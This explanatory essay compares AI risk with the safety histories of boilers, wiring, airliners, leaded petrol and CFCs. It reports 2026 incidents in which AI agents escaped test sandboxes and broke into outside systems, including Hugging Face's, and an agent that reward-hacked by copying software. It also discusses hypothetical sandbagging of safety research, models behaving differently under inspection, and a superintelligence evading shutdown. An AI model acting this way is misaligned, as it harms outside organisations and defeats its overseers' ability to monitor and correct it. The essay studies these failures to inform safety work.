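AI also runs on networks and devices that people already have. A much-cited survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that trying a chatbot costs little, while a computer was expensive, and that most people in the survey used AI infrequently. In the same survey, generative AI accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of all work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may even have spread more slowly than computers, once intensity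 of use is counted.

Those figures describe an earlier generation of products. More than a billion people now use AI, and some companies depend on it heavily. The AI Futures Project notes that by mid-2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was already saying that AI wrote 30 percent of the company's code. Hours of use have also become a poorer measure of how intensively people use AI. Consulting a chatbot requires time typing and reading, but a person can spend two minutes giving an agent a task that it then works on all night.

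AI also differs from factory motors in how it is updated. An installed motor stayed the same until its owner replaced it, so faults in a new design reached only the people who bought that design. An AI company can change the model behind a popular product overnight for millions of people who never chose the new version. Slow adoption of the original product therefore gives little protection against faults in later versions. In July 2025 the social network X updated its built-in chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and produced violent abuse for hours. The AI Futures Project notes that X took Grok down only briefly, and that millions of people then went on using it to answer factual questions.

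Companies could restore some of the protection by releasing each update in stages. If a company with 500 million users gives an update to 1 percent of them for the first week, a fault that shows up that week affects at most 5 million people. A staged release works only for faults that ordinary use reveals quickly.

### Who sets the pace

The AI Futures Project thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis predictors because each purchase required meetings, money, technical staff and training. Doctors can open a chatbot without any of that. The group cites a 2024 study in which 76 percent of the doctors surveyed used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and one of the group's members, a doctor, found the figure believable. A hospital's caution protects patients less when its staff can bypass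 it.

The group also doubts that hours of use measure AI's importance. When the US government announced new tariffs in April 2025, several news outlets reported that officials might have taken the formula for them from a chatbot, because popular chatbots gave much the same one. The government denied this. But if an official had done so, a few minutes of use would have affected the world economy.

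According to the group, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their products and can use a new model immediately, including for AI research. By mid-2025, 51 percent of government employees in one survey were using AI daily or several times a week, and the US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay leaves out military AI, so it does not address the group's point about armed forces.

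The two sides are partly answering different questions. Average use is the right measure for predicting wages and economic growth, because one reckless firm has almost no effect on either. The least careful user may matter more for catastrophic accidents. If each of 100 organisations has an independent 5 percent chance of deploying a dangerous system without testing it, the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent.

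The harm from that recklessness still depends on who is reckless. A law firm that files cases a chatbot invented harms its clients and its own reputation, and other firms can learn from the mistake. An army that gives an untested system control of weapons could harm people in several countries before anyone else can learn from the mistake. The AI Futures Project's argument is therefore strongest for the three groups it names, and much weaker for the millions of ordinary firms that make up most of the economy.

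Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that their argument about misuse doesn't rest on slow diffusion. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They say that their labour-market argument depends on the speed of diffusion, but that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society can absorb attacks.

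### Risks that slow diffusion can still reduce

Slow diffusion can still reduce accidents in places that adopt AI cautiously, such as hospitals, courts and power stations. If one hospital tries a diagnostic system and finds that it misses cases, the others can avoid it. When AI displaces jobs, slow diffusion also gives workers time to retrain and governments time to adjust taxes and benefits. Both benefits depend on a trial period long enough for people to notice problems. They also depend on the system behaving the same way after the trial as during it, and an AI agent with lasting aims of its own might have a reason to behave differently.

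Slow diffusion protects much less against deliberate attacks. A criminal who uses AI to find a flaw in a hospital's software can act the same day, while the hospital may need months to approve a new defence. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems that are often poorly defended, so faster adoption of defensive AI could make these places safer. Biological attacks are slower because an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, which AI doesn't supply by itself.

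Slow diffusion also does not protect people from a system that spreads without anyone adopting it. An AI agent that could copy itself onto other computers could spread this way, as the Slammer worm did, though it would need far more powerful machines. Customers' caution cannot help either if the danger arises inside an AI company, while staff are testing a system or using it for research. Any useful delay would then have to come from the company, before it gives the system to its own staff.

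## Correction after visible failures

Delay makes a technology safer only if people use the time to find and fix its faults. According to the correction explanation, people used each past general-purpose technology, saw it fail, and fixed the design or the rules before the harm became irreparable. This repeated process is called iterative correction. It depends on visible failures, which are failures that people notice and can trace to their cause in time to act.

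This explanation requires only that people survived their mistakes and learned from them, not that they foresaw the dangers. The people who built the first boilers, power lines and airliners misjudged many of those dangers.

### The steps from failure to repair

The history of the Comet, the first jet airliner, includes every step that correction requires.

| Step | What it needs | The Comet |
|---|---|---|
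| Use | Enough use for a fault to appear | Passengers began flying on it in 1952 |
| Failure | Damage that people can recover from | Two aircraft broke up in the air in 1954, killing 56 people |
| Notice | Somebody who can tell that something has gone wrong | An airliner that never arrives is hard to miss |
| Diagnosis | Surviving evidence, and people free to study it | Investigators repeatedly pressurised a cabin in a water tank until metal fatigue split it open |
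| Remedy | A workable fix, and somebody with the power to require it | The manufacturer redesigned the cabin |
| Spread | A way for others to learn of the fix, and a reason to adopt it | Other manufacturers tested their own jets for fatigue |

Skipping a step, such as finding the cause of a failure, can be fatal. After the first of the two crashes, engineers made dozens of modifications without knowing what had caused it. Airlines then resumed flights, and the second crash came 16 days later.

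People may also know about a fault and do nothing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that people usually knew about the hazards before a disaster, but that social, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, for example, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal could fail in the cold. At Boeing, business pressure led the company to suppress safety work on a new system in its 737 MAX airliner. A crash in October 2018 made the danger visible, but airlines kept flying the aircraft until a second crash in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

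### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave one of the best-known defences of learning from failure. He described trial and error as accepting small dangers to avoid or reduce big ones. He contrasted it with "trial without error", a rule that would keep a technology out of use until its developers had solved the problems it would create. The economist David Pearce had proposed such a rule.

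Wildavsky argued that nobody can solve a problem they haven't discovered, and that many problems appear only when people use the technology. A rule against risky trials would therefore stop people from learning about the risks. It could also make them less safe, because people who never try a new drug or a new kind of heating remain exposed to the dangers of the old one. He also criticised the argument that the smallest probability of an irreversible disaster outweighs every other consideration. He thought this argument would stop all change, because people can imagine such a disaster for almost any new chemical.

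His case is strong when each trial carries only a small danger. It also works against people who object to a technology without giving a reason to think a disaster is likely. But accepting small dangers to avoid big ones is not an option when a single trial could cause a big one.

Even when every failure is small, people may learn of the harm too late to act. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, he wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*). By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. When scientists traced the smog of Los Angeles to car exhaust in the 1950s, the city already depended on cars.

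The Collingridge dilemma does not always prevent correction. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), environmental law professor Edward Parson reviews several decades of experience with the dilemma. He separates the knowledge needed to choose a remedy from the control needed to impose one, and finds that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

| How well managed | Kind of risk | Examples | Knowledge | Control |
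|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | New technology that does harm in a familiar way | Exhaust from a new engine | Good | Contested, but easier to win as the harm grows |
| Well | Complex systems with precaution built in | Nuclear power, airlines | Limited | Strong, because there are few operators and most are competent |
| Well | Extreme risks from scientific research | Early genetic engineering, particle colliders | Very weak | Very strong, through research funding and close networks of scientists |
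| Badly | Newly discovered ways of doing harm | Ozone loss, acid rain | Weak at first | Weak, because businesses already depend on the product |
| Badly | Harm that depends on how people and governments react | Smartphones, climate engineering | Weak | Weak, because rules must reach many users and may restrict their freedom |
| Badly | Vaguely defined technologies | AI, synthetic biology | Weak | Weak, because rules easily miss their target |

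Parson qualifies these successes. He notes that regulators usually let millions of polluting cars onto the road before cleaning them up, which works only if the environment can absorb the damage without suddenly collapsing. He also accepts that physicists and biologists may simply have been lucky that their riskiest experiments did no harm.

Parson puts AI in the last row, which fits AI as a whole, from spam filters to coding agents. Developing the strongest models is more like nuclear power and airlines, because a few expert companies do it in a small number of data centres. That should make control easier, although AI has nothing like the political agreement on strict rules that Parson finds in aviation. Where waiting to learn about a risk would be too dangerous, he suggests intervening earlier in development, including in research, with rules that regulators can tighten or loosen as they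 learn more. This would keep some of the trial-and-error learning that Wildavsky defends while limiting which trials people run.

### Boilers, power lines and airliners

American boilers show how slow correction can be when failures are limited. In 1865 the boilers of the steamship *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, and more than 1,500 people died. Nobody ever established the cause. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, counts 159 boiler explosions in 1880, the year engineers founded the society, and more than 2,000 over the following decade. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so on average at least one boiler in 500 exploded each year. Typical working pressures rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890.

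After the 1905 boiler explosion in Brockton, Massachusetts, a committee of engineers wrote rules on pressure limits and the performance of parts such as rivets, and the state legislature endorsed them. In 1914, nearly half a century after the *Sultana* exploded, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first full Boiler Code. Some boiler makers fought it, and one accused the society of underhand dealing and of trying to sabotage his company.

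The National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) reports 2,612 incidents in North America in 1995 and 2,087 in 1996. These figures aren't comparable with the number of explosions in 1880, because incidents include lesser failures such as a boiler running low on water. In 1996 there was only one injury for every 27 incidents, which implies about 77 injuries. The code deserves much of the credit for the improvement since 1880, but factories also replaced many of their steam engines with electric motors. Inspectors now also record rule violations, which far outnumber incidents, so people can correct some faults before they cause a failure.

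New York fixed its power lines faster because the failures were so public. In 1889 a repairman died in a tangle of overhead wires above a lunchtime crowd in Manhattan that included several city politicians. Clarke and Cooke (2022) describe what followed in *The 'Old AI'*, though they warn that they are not historians and that their account may contain an important error. Electric companies sought court injunctions against regulation, but the city began to require them to bury high-voltage lines. For a short time in 1889 and 1890, most of the city's electricity was off while workers buried the lines, and New Yorkers celebrated the New Year largely by candle and gas light.

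People with a commercial interest tried to influence what the public blamed for the deaths. Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, blamed his competitors' alternating current and wanted the authorities to ban it. He argued that burying the wires would only move the deaths into houses and shops. Gas companies encouraged the public to go back to gas lamps, even though these caused more fires and deaths than electric ones. These arguments didn't prevail in the end, but they spread fear about the wrong things, and some New Yorkers refused to have electric doorbells.

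Airlines have the best record of correction. Eguiluz and colleagues report that in 1959 a passenger in the United States or Canada faced a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal accident on each departure. The latest rate they give, for the United States or the European Union, is 1 in 29 million, more than 1,000 times lower. The worldwide rate is higher, with seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024.

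Eguiluz and colleagues credit regulation for making aviation safer, including the creation of a single American aviation authority in 1958 and systematic safety assessments from the 1980s. Better engines, radar and weather forecasts also helped, so regulation doesn't explain the whole improvement. Aviation also meets the conditions for correction unusually well. Nobody can hide a crash, flight recorders preserve evidence, and a few manufacturers can apply one fix to thousands of aircraft. Airlines also track failures that hurt nobody, so they can keep learning now that crashes are rare.

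### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

Leaded petrol failed visibly within two years of going on sale, but the remedy took generations. Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking, and the fuel went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 the compound poisoned workers at a refinery in New Jersey. Some became delirious and five died. The makers suspended sales in 1925, but an expert committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed the next year.

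Factories became safer because the workers' deaths were visible, but the harm from leaded petrol's exhaust fumes was much harder to see. Small amounts of lead damage children's brains without making them obviously ill, and because almost everyone breathed the fumes, researchers had hardly any unexposed people to compare them with. The industry also paid for most of the research on lead's safety over the next four decades. The United States began reducing lead in petrol in the 1970s, and by about 1990 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood had fallen by more than three quarters. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

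The ozone layer, which protects life on the ground from ultraviolet light, came closer to disaster. Thomas Midgley, who had led the work on leaded petrol, also led the invention of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. CFCs were themselves a correction, because early refrigerators used poisonous or flammable gases, and leaks had killed people. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable, and manufacturers later also used them in spray cans and foam. Nobody knew they could harm the upper atmosphere until 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed how they could destroy ozone.

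In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely each spring. A NASA satellite had also measured the low values, but the software had flagged them as probable errors. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, in 1987. That was 59 years after CFCs were invented, but only 13 years after Molina and Rowland discovered that CFCs could destroy ozone. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover around 2066.

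Parson uses ozone loss as an example of a newly discovered way of causing harm, where scientists still disagree and businesses that might be regulated dispute the evidence. In this case there was enough time for that argument. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen later pointed out that this was partly luck, because bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought that if industry had based its chemicals on bromine instead, there could have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

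### When one failure could be the last

Whether correction is a safe strategy depends on how likely each failure is to be irrecoverable. Suppose people need to go through n failures before they understand a technology well enough to make it safe, and each failure independently has a probability q of being irrecoverable. They survive any one failure with probability 1 − q, so

P(surviving long enough to learn) = (1 − q)^n

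| Chance that a failure is irrecoverable (q) | Survival with 5 failures | Survival with 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 99.9995% | 99.998% |
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 36% |

Wildavsky's advice to learn by trial and error is sound if people need 20 failures to learn enough and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. If that chance is one in twenty, a disaster will probably happen before they finish learning.

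Americans put up with more than 2,000 boiler explosions in the 1880s and still had no national code. This was survivable because a boiler's capability is bounded, which made q, the probability that a single explosion would end humanity, practically zero. If q had been only 0.001, humanity would have had about a 14 percent chance of surviving 2,000 explosions. The good record of correction therefore depended heavily on bounded capability, and it would be a mistake to expect the same result where failures are larger.

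The formula treats q as fixed, but in a technology that keeps getting more powerful, later failures may be more dangerous than early ones. Suppose q is 0.0001 for the first failure and doubles with each one after that. The chance of surviving ten failures is then about 90 percent. The last failure accounts for about half of the total risk, while the first five together carry a risk of only about 0.3 percent. People therefore gain most by learning as much as they can from the early, less dangerous failures, but this helps much less if those failures differ in kind from the later ones.

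### AI agents outside their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The tests measured the agents' ability to attack software, and some of the agents had gone looking for answers to tasks they couldn't solve. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows the steps of correction in detail.

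An OpenAI team saw the first signs in late May, when it found an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity overloaded an internal service. The security team closed one route, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume, though the people in charge didn't yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

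By 8 July the agents were online and exchanging messages again. Within days they were running their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and they copied some private data. OpenAI had repeated the Comet engineers' mistake of making repairs before diagnosing the problem. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in. Three days later, an alert led OpenAI to discover its own agents' role.

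Outsiders couldn't diagnose the failure without OpenAI's help. Three days after the disclosure, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened* (Fortune, 2026) described the pressure on the company, which had promised a technical report but given no date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, and METR and the research group Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same day.

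OpenAI found several causes. In the main test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up, and training had sometimes rewarded them for getting round restrictions. The company's existing system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before they entered Hugging Face's systems, but OpenAI hadn't applied it to these tests.

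OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. It now requires monitoring for such tests and expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

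OpenAI's disclosure also led a competitor, Anthropic, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, with incidents dating back to April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. These incidents might have stayed hidden if OpenAI's failure had not come to light. Axios reports that Meta later disclosed similar behaviour by its own models.

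Anthropic's diagnosis changed over the following weeks. At first the company thought the incidents were closer to a fault in the test set-up than to an alignment failure. Some evidence supported this, since its newest model stopped once it recognised that its target was real. But an older model carried on after recognising a real system, and another considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it was not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to both poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of them "motivated reasoning". A later scan by Anthropic found four incidents in total, all in tests built by the same partner.

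Diagnosing the cause correctly matters because different causes need different remedies. A company can fix a wrong network setting in an afternoon, but changing how a model responds to obstacles requires changes to training and evidence that they worked. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that talk of "rogue agency" in the Hugging Face case treats software as if it had a human mind, and that such metaphors mislead regulators. The warning about language is fair, but OpenAI's records include agents that questioned whether their actions were permitted and then went ahead, and a remedy that ignored this would address only part of the cause.

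The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, complains that society is dealing with AI's problems by "afterthought, rather than forethought". Wildavsky might reply that people made boilers and airliners safe by afterthought. That reply would be reasonable for the 2026 incidents, because the damage was limited and the companies learned a great deal from them. Marcus's complaint becomes stronger as agents become more capable, since each failure may then do more damage before anyone can respond.

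### The official response

Governments have moved faster on AI than American legislators did on boilers. The European Union's AI Act let the European Commission enforce its rules on developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office requested information from both companies after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January, and could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

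The AI Act may not cover these failures, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but Stanciuc notes that legal experts have questioned this. The dispute exposes a gap in laws modelled on older technologies. Regulators could concentrate on boilers in use because a boiler did little harm until somebody installed it, but these agents did damage before any customer had them.

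The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that the Commission is also looking into an older case, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website in May. The incident became public only in September, after the Hugging Face breach, which an earlier warning might have helped prevent.

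In the United States, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September, only ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. But the accord's commitments are voluntary, and companies can abandon them more easily than they can ignore a law.

In 2022 Clarke and Cooke worried that governments would respond to an AI warning shot by regulating only the company or use involved, without addressing the general causes. The European Commission's requests partly avoid this problem. They went to two companies whose agents had escaped, but according to Bot Mutiny the requests covered general matters such as security, external evaluation and monitoring.

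### Failures that stay hidden

People overlooked the harm from lead and CFCs because they weren't looking in the right place, or because somebody profited from their not looking. An AI system's own behaviour can also conceal a failure.

OpenAI found an example while investigating the Hugging Face breach. During training, an agent asked to recreate a piece of software had broken into the original program, copied it and received a high reward, which made the failure look like a success. Complex cheating of this kind had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the breach, but OpenAI noticed the trend only when it reviewed the records afterwards.

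A model could also conceal a failure by deliberately doing poor work without saying so. Suppose a company asks a model for help with safety research, and the model does less than it could. Staff could discuss and correct an open refusal, but this poor work looks like an honest attempt at a hard problem.

Such a failure would especially hinder correction, because AI companies increasingly use AI for research on diagnosing and repairing faults in AI, including this one. Staff might catch it by giving the model tasks with known answers and checking whether it does worse when they describe the work as safety research. But much safety research has no known answers, so poor work could be mistaken for ordinary lack of progress.

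There is also evidence that failures are getting harder to notice. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

Hidden failures make learning more dangerous. If people notice only a quarter of all failures, they have to live through about 80 to learn from 20. With q at 0.01, their chance of surviving long enough falls from 82 percent to about 45 percent. This assumes that hidden failures are as dangerous as visible ones, but they could be more dangerous, because nobody is trying to contain them.

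Researchers can search for unnoticed failures in AI systems without waiting for an accident, as Anthropic did when it reviewed its old test runs. These searches serve the same purpose as boiler inspections, but an AI model, unlike a boiler, may behave differently when it is being inspected.

### Checkpoints before a catastrophe

Some people think correction will protect us even from superintelligence, because humanity would have to pass several points at which it could stop. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. People would have to build a dangerous system, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof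 computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI causing human extinction and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried.

Swoboda and colleagues don't find the later checkpoints reassuring. By definition, a superintelligence would be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it might obtain resources or weapons without anyone deciding to hand them over. It could copy itself elsewhere before anyone tried to shut it down, or make itself so important to power grids and banks that a shutdown would do great damage. These objections assume that the system would try to keep itself running, which is less certain than its ability to do so.

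They see more promise in stopping before anyone builds such a system, but this requires people to recognise the danger and then cooperate. Recognition is difficult because new models can have abilities that nobody predicted, and researchers understand little of how these models work. The summer of 2026 provided modest evidence on Schmidt's question. People at OpenAI noticed that agents were breaking their restrictions, but when they had the chance to stop the test on 27 June, they decided that stopping wasn't necessary.

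Cooperation may be a little easier than Swoboda and colleagues expected. They pointed out that no leading company joined the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter. In 2026 OpenAI paused some training, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic did too. But both companies paused only after agents had broken into other organisations' systems. To stop a system whose first serious failure might be irrecoverable, they would have to pause in response to a warning alone, while competitors who doubted the warning kept training.

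## Human ownership

According to the human-ownership explanation, past technologies stayed safe because each machine had an identifiable owner. OpenAI and Anthropic could pause their training in 2026 because they, too, owned the systems that had misbehaved.

Ownership did three things:

- It gave somebody the power to stop the machine. A mill owner could order the stoker to put out the fire.
- It gave that person a reason to look after the machine and its surroundings, since a bursting boiler would wreck the owner's own mill.
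- It gave injured people somebody to sue.

One person doesn't always have all three. A railway's shareholders profit from its trains but can't stop one, while a driver can stop the train but doesn't own it.

### How liability turns into care

An owner's self-interest covers only the owner's losses. Legal liability adds the losses of workers and neighbours, which makes more precautions worth paying for. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known version of the rule, under which an owner is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The precaution is worth taking if

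cost of precaution < reduction in the chance of an accident × loss if it happens

Suppose a yearly inspection costs $40 and cuts the chance of an explosion from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000. An explosion would destroy $5,000 of the owner's property and do $45,000 of harm to other people. (These figures are invented.)

| What an explosion costs the owner | Loss | Expected saving from inspection, per year | Worth $40? |
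|---|---|---|---|
| Own property only | $5,000 | $7.50 | No |
| Own property and all the harm to others | $50,000 | $75 | Yes |
| Own property and a third of the harm to others, because the remaining victims can't prove their case | $20,000 | $30 | No |
| Everything the owner has, which is only $20,000 | $20,000 | $30 | No |

For much of the nineteenth century, British boiler owners were close to the situation described in the first row. Bartrip explains in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that few injured workers could afford to sue. Those who did usually lost if a fellow worker had caused the accident, if they had knowingly accepted the danger, or if they had been careless themselves. A boiler-maker told a parliamentary committee in 1871 that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt".

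Criminal law did little more. Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, describes an explosion at Batley that killed 16 people. The owner had put a large stone on the safety valve to raise the pressure, yet the coroner's jury called the explosion accidental. He went to prison for manslaughter only after MPs complained and the Home Secretary ordered an expert inquiry.

### Boiler insurers and wiring rules

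Insurance can weaken the effect of liability, because an owner with a policy has less to lose from an accident. The Manchester Steam Users' Association, which the engineer William Fairbairn helped to found in 1855, opposed boiler insurance for this reason. It inspected its members' boilers but at first paid nothing if one exploded. Bartrip reports that some owners did not join because they wanted cover, and in 1859 a rival company began to sell inspection and insurance together. The association lost business and began to offer cover itself five years later. By 1874 it had 2,689 boilers under inspection and guaranteed each for £300, according to Electric Scotland.

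Inspection allowed boiler owners to be insured without becoming careless. An insurer that had promised to pay for explosions had a reason to look for corroded plates, and it could refuse to renew the policy if the owner ignored its advice. It also saw far more boilers than any one owner did, so it could learn which designs and habits were dangerous.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought this business to the United States in 1866, the year after the *Sultana* explosion. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written for the company's fiftieth anniversary, reports that in the early days $4,000 of cover for a plant with two boilers cost about $40 a year. Inspection took up about half of all premium income, so customers were paying largely to prevent explosions. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous.

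Fire insurers did something similar for electricity. Clarke and Cooke report that the New York Board of Fire Underwriters published rules for safe wiring in 1881, a year before Edison began selling power in the city. Owners paid less for fire insurance if their buildings followed the rules and used approved products. In 1898 Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation that grew out of the insurance business, published a list of approved devices and fittings. Boiler inspectors had to visit every boiler, but a laboratory could test one type of switch and approve thousands of copies.

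### Whether inspected boilers failed less often

According to Hansard, the Earl of Derby told the House of Lords in 1882 that boiler explosions had killed 1,051 people since 1865, but that none of these deaths involved boilers belonging to the Manchester association's members. Britain had between 100,000 and 200,000 boilers. If the association's 2,689 had been as deadly as the average, they would have killed roughly 14 to 28 people over those years.

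That gap is too large to attribute to luck, but inspection may not explain all of it. Witnesses told the parliamentary committee of 1870 that the firms paying for inspection were the careful ones, which kept their boilers in good order anyway. The association's president also had an interest in the record looking good, because he used it to support the 1882 bill he introduced in the Commons.

Evidence about the causes of explosions avoids the problem of careful customers. In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, Marten classified 219 British explosions from the late 1860s and concluded that regular examination would have revealed nearly all the faults responsible. Marten was chief engineer of a boiler insurer, but his reasoning doesn't depend on who bought insurance. Corrosion thins a plate over months or years, and an inspector who goes inside the boiler can usually see it.

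National figures are less clear. Bartrip finds that deaths from boiler explosions fell after about 1870 while boiler use grew, but better steel and machine riveting arrived in the same period. According to Hansard, the minister responsible told the Commons in 1895 that about one boiler in 2,000 still exploded each year, the same as in 1871. But he was guessing at the number of boilers, and officials probably heard about more explosions after 1882, when the law began requiring owners to report them.

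American railways mostly didn't insure their locomotive boilers. Fitch writes that these boilers had a very bad record until a federal regulator took control of their design and inspection, after which explosions noticeably decreased. Inspection therefore seems to have mattered more than the insurance policy. Insurers contributed mainly by paying for inspections before governments required them.

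### Where ownership failed to protect people

Most owners did not buy this protection. In 1870 fewer than one in five British boilers were under independent inspection, and insurers had no power to condemn a dangerous one. They could cancel the policy, but Bartrip mentions owners who kept using boilers an insurer had rejected, sometimes with disastrous results.

Competition also made insurers reluctant to press owners about safety. In June 1895 eleven boilers exploded together at Redcar and killed twelve men. According to an MP's account in Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1900), the insurer had examined the boilers and recommended changes but hadn't pressed the owner to make them. The MP thought the insurer was afraid of losing the customer. The policy covered all eleven boilers for only £500, so the insurer also had little money at stake.

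Insurance without inspection could make people less careful. A newspaper report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Steam Boilers* describes an insured boiler in Halifax that nobody had examined from the inside for more than four years. The owners believed it was perfectly safe, but it burst and killed one of them, along with the manager and four workmen.

Owners who knew of a danger sometimes hid it, particularly when it harmed other people. By the 1930s, executives at Johns-Manville, an American company that made asbestos insulation for boilers and pipes, knew that asbestos dust damaged workers' lungs and tried to hide this. The diseases took decades to appear, so the managers who saved money by hiding the danger rarely had to deal with the claims. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1982, when it faced about 16,500 lawsuits.

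Bankruptcy limits how well liability can deter companies from taking the largest risks. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, whether it destroys a city or ends humanity. If an action carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of either disaster, the company's expected loss is at most $100 million. After an irrecoverable outcome, there might also be no court left to sue in. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of an uninsurable catastrophe. His proposal could work if such accidents happen before a catastrophe and courts can estimate the risk they reveal.

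None of this restrains an owner who wants to do harm. Being able to stop a machine does not protect people from a government that uses the machine to attack its neighbours, and the threat of punishment in court cannot deter a bomber who expects to die.

### Who controls an AI system

Like a mill owner, an AI company that runs its own models can switch off its machines, would lose customers after a disaster, and has money to pay damages. However, an owner can stop a system only after noticing something is wrong. OpenAI, for example, learned of its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in only after the break-in was public.

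Responsibility for an AI agent's actions is also harder to assign. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the user who gave the instruction, the firm that built the product and the developer of the underlying model can blame one another. Boiler makers, owners and stokers also blamed one another after an explosion, but an engineer could examine the broken plates. With AI, the evidence is often in private company records, and the model may not repeat its mistake when investigators test it.

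Ownership gives much less protection when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can't switch off other people's copies. Each copy has somebody in charge, but that person may be anonymous, careless or unable to pay. A victim of an AI-written fraud may not be able to tell which of a dozen models wrote the message. Many users therefore fall in the last two rows of the inspection example, where liability is too weak to make precautions worth their cost.

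### Courts and insurers in 2025 and 2026

Courts and legislators have mostly refused to let companies treat an AI system as the responsible party. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

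The law is less settled on what victims have to prove. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product-liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

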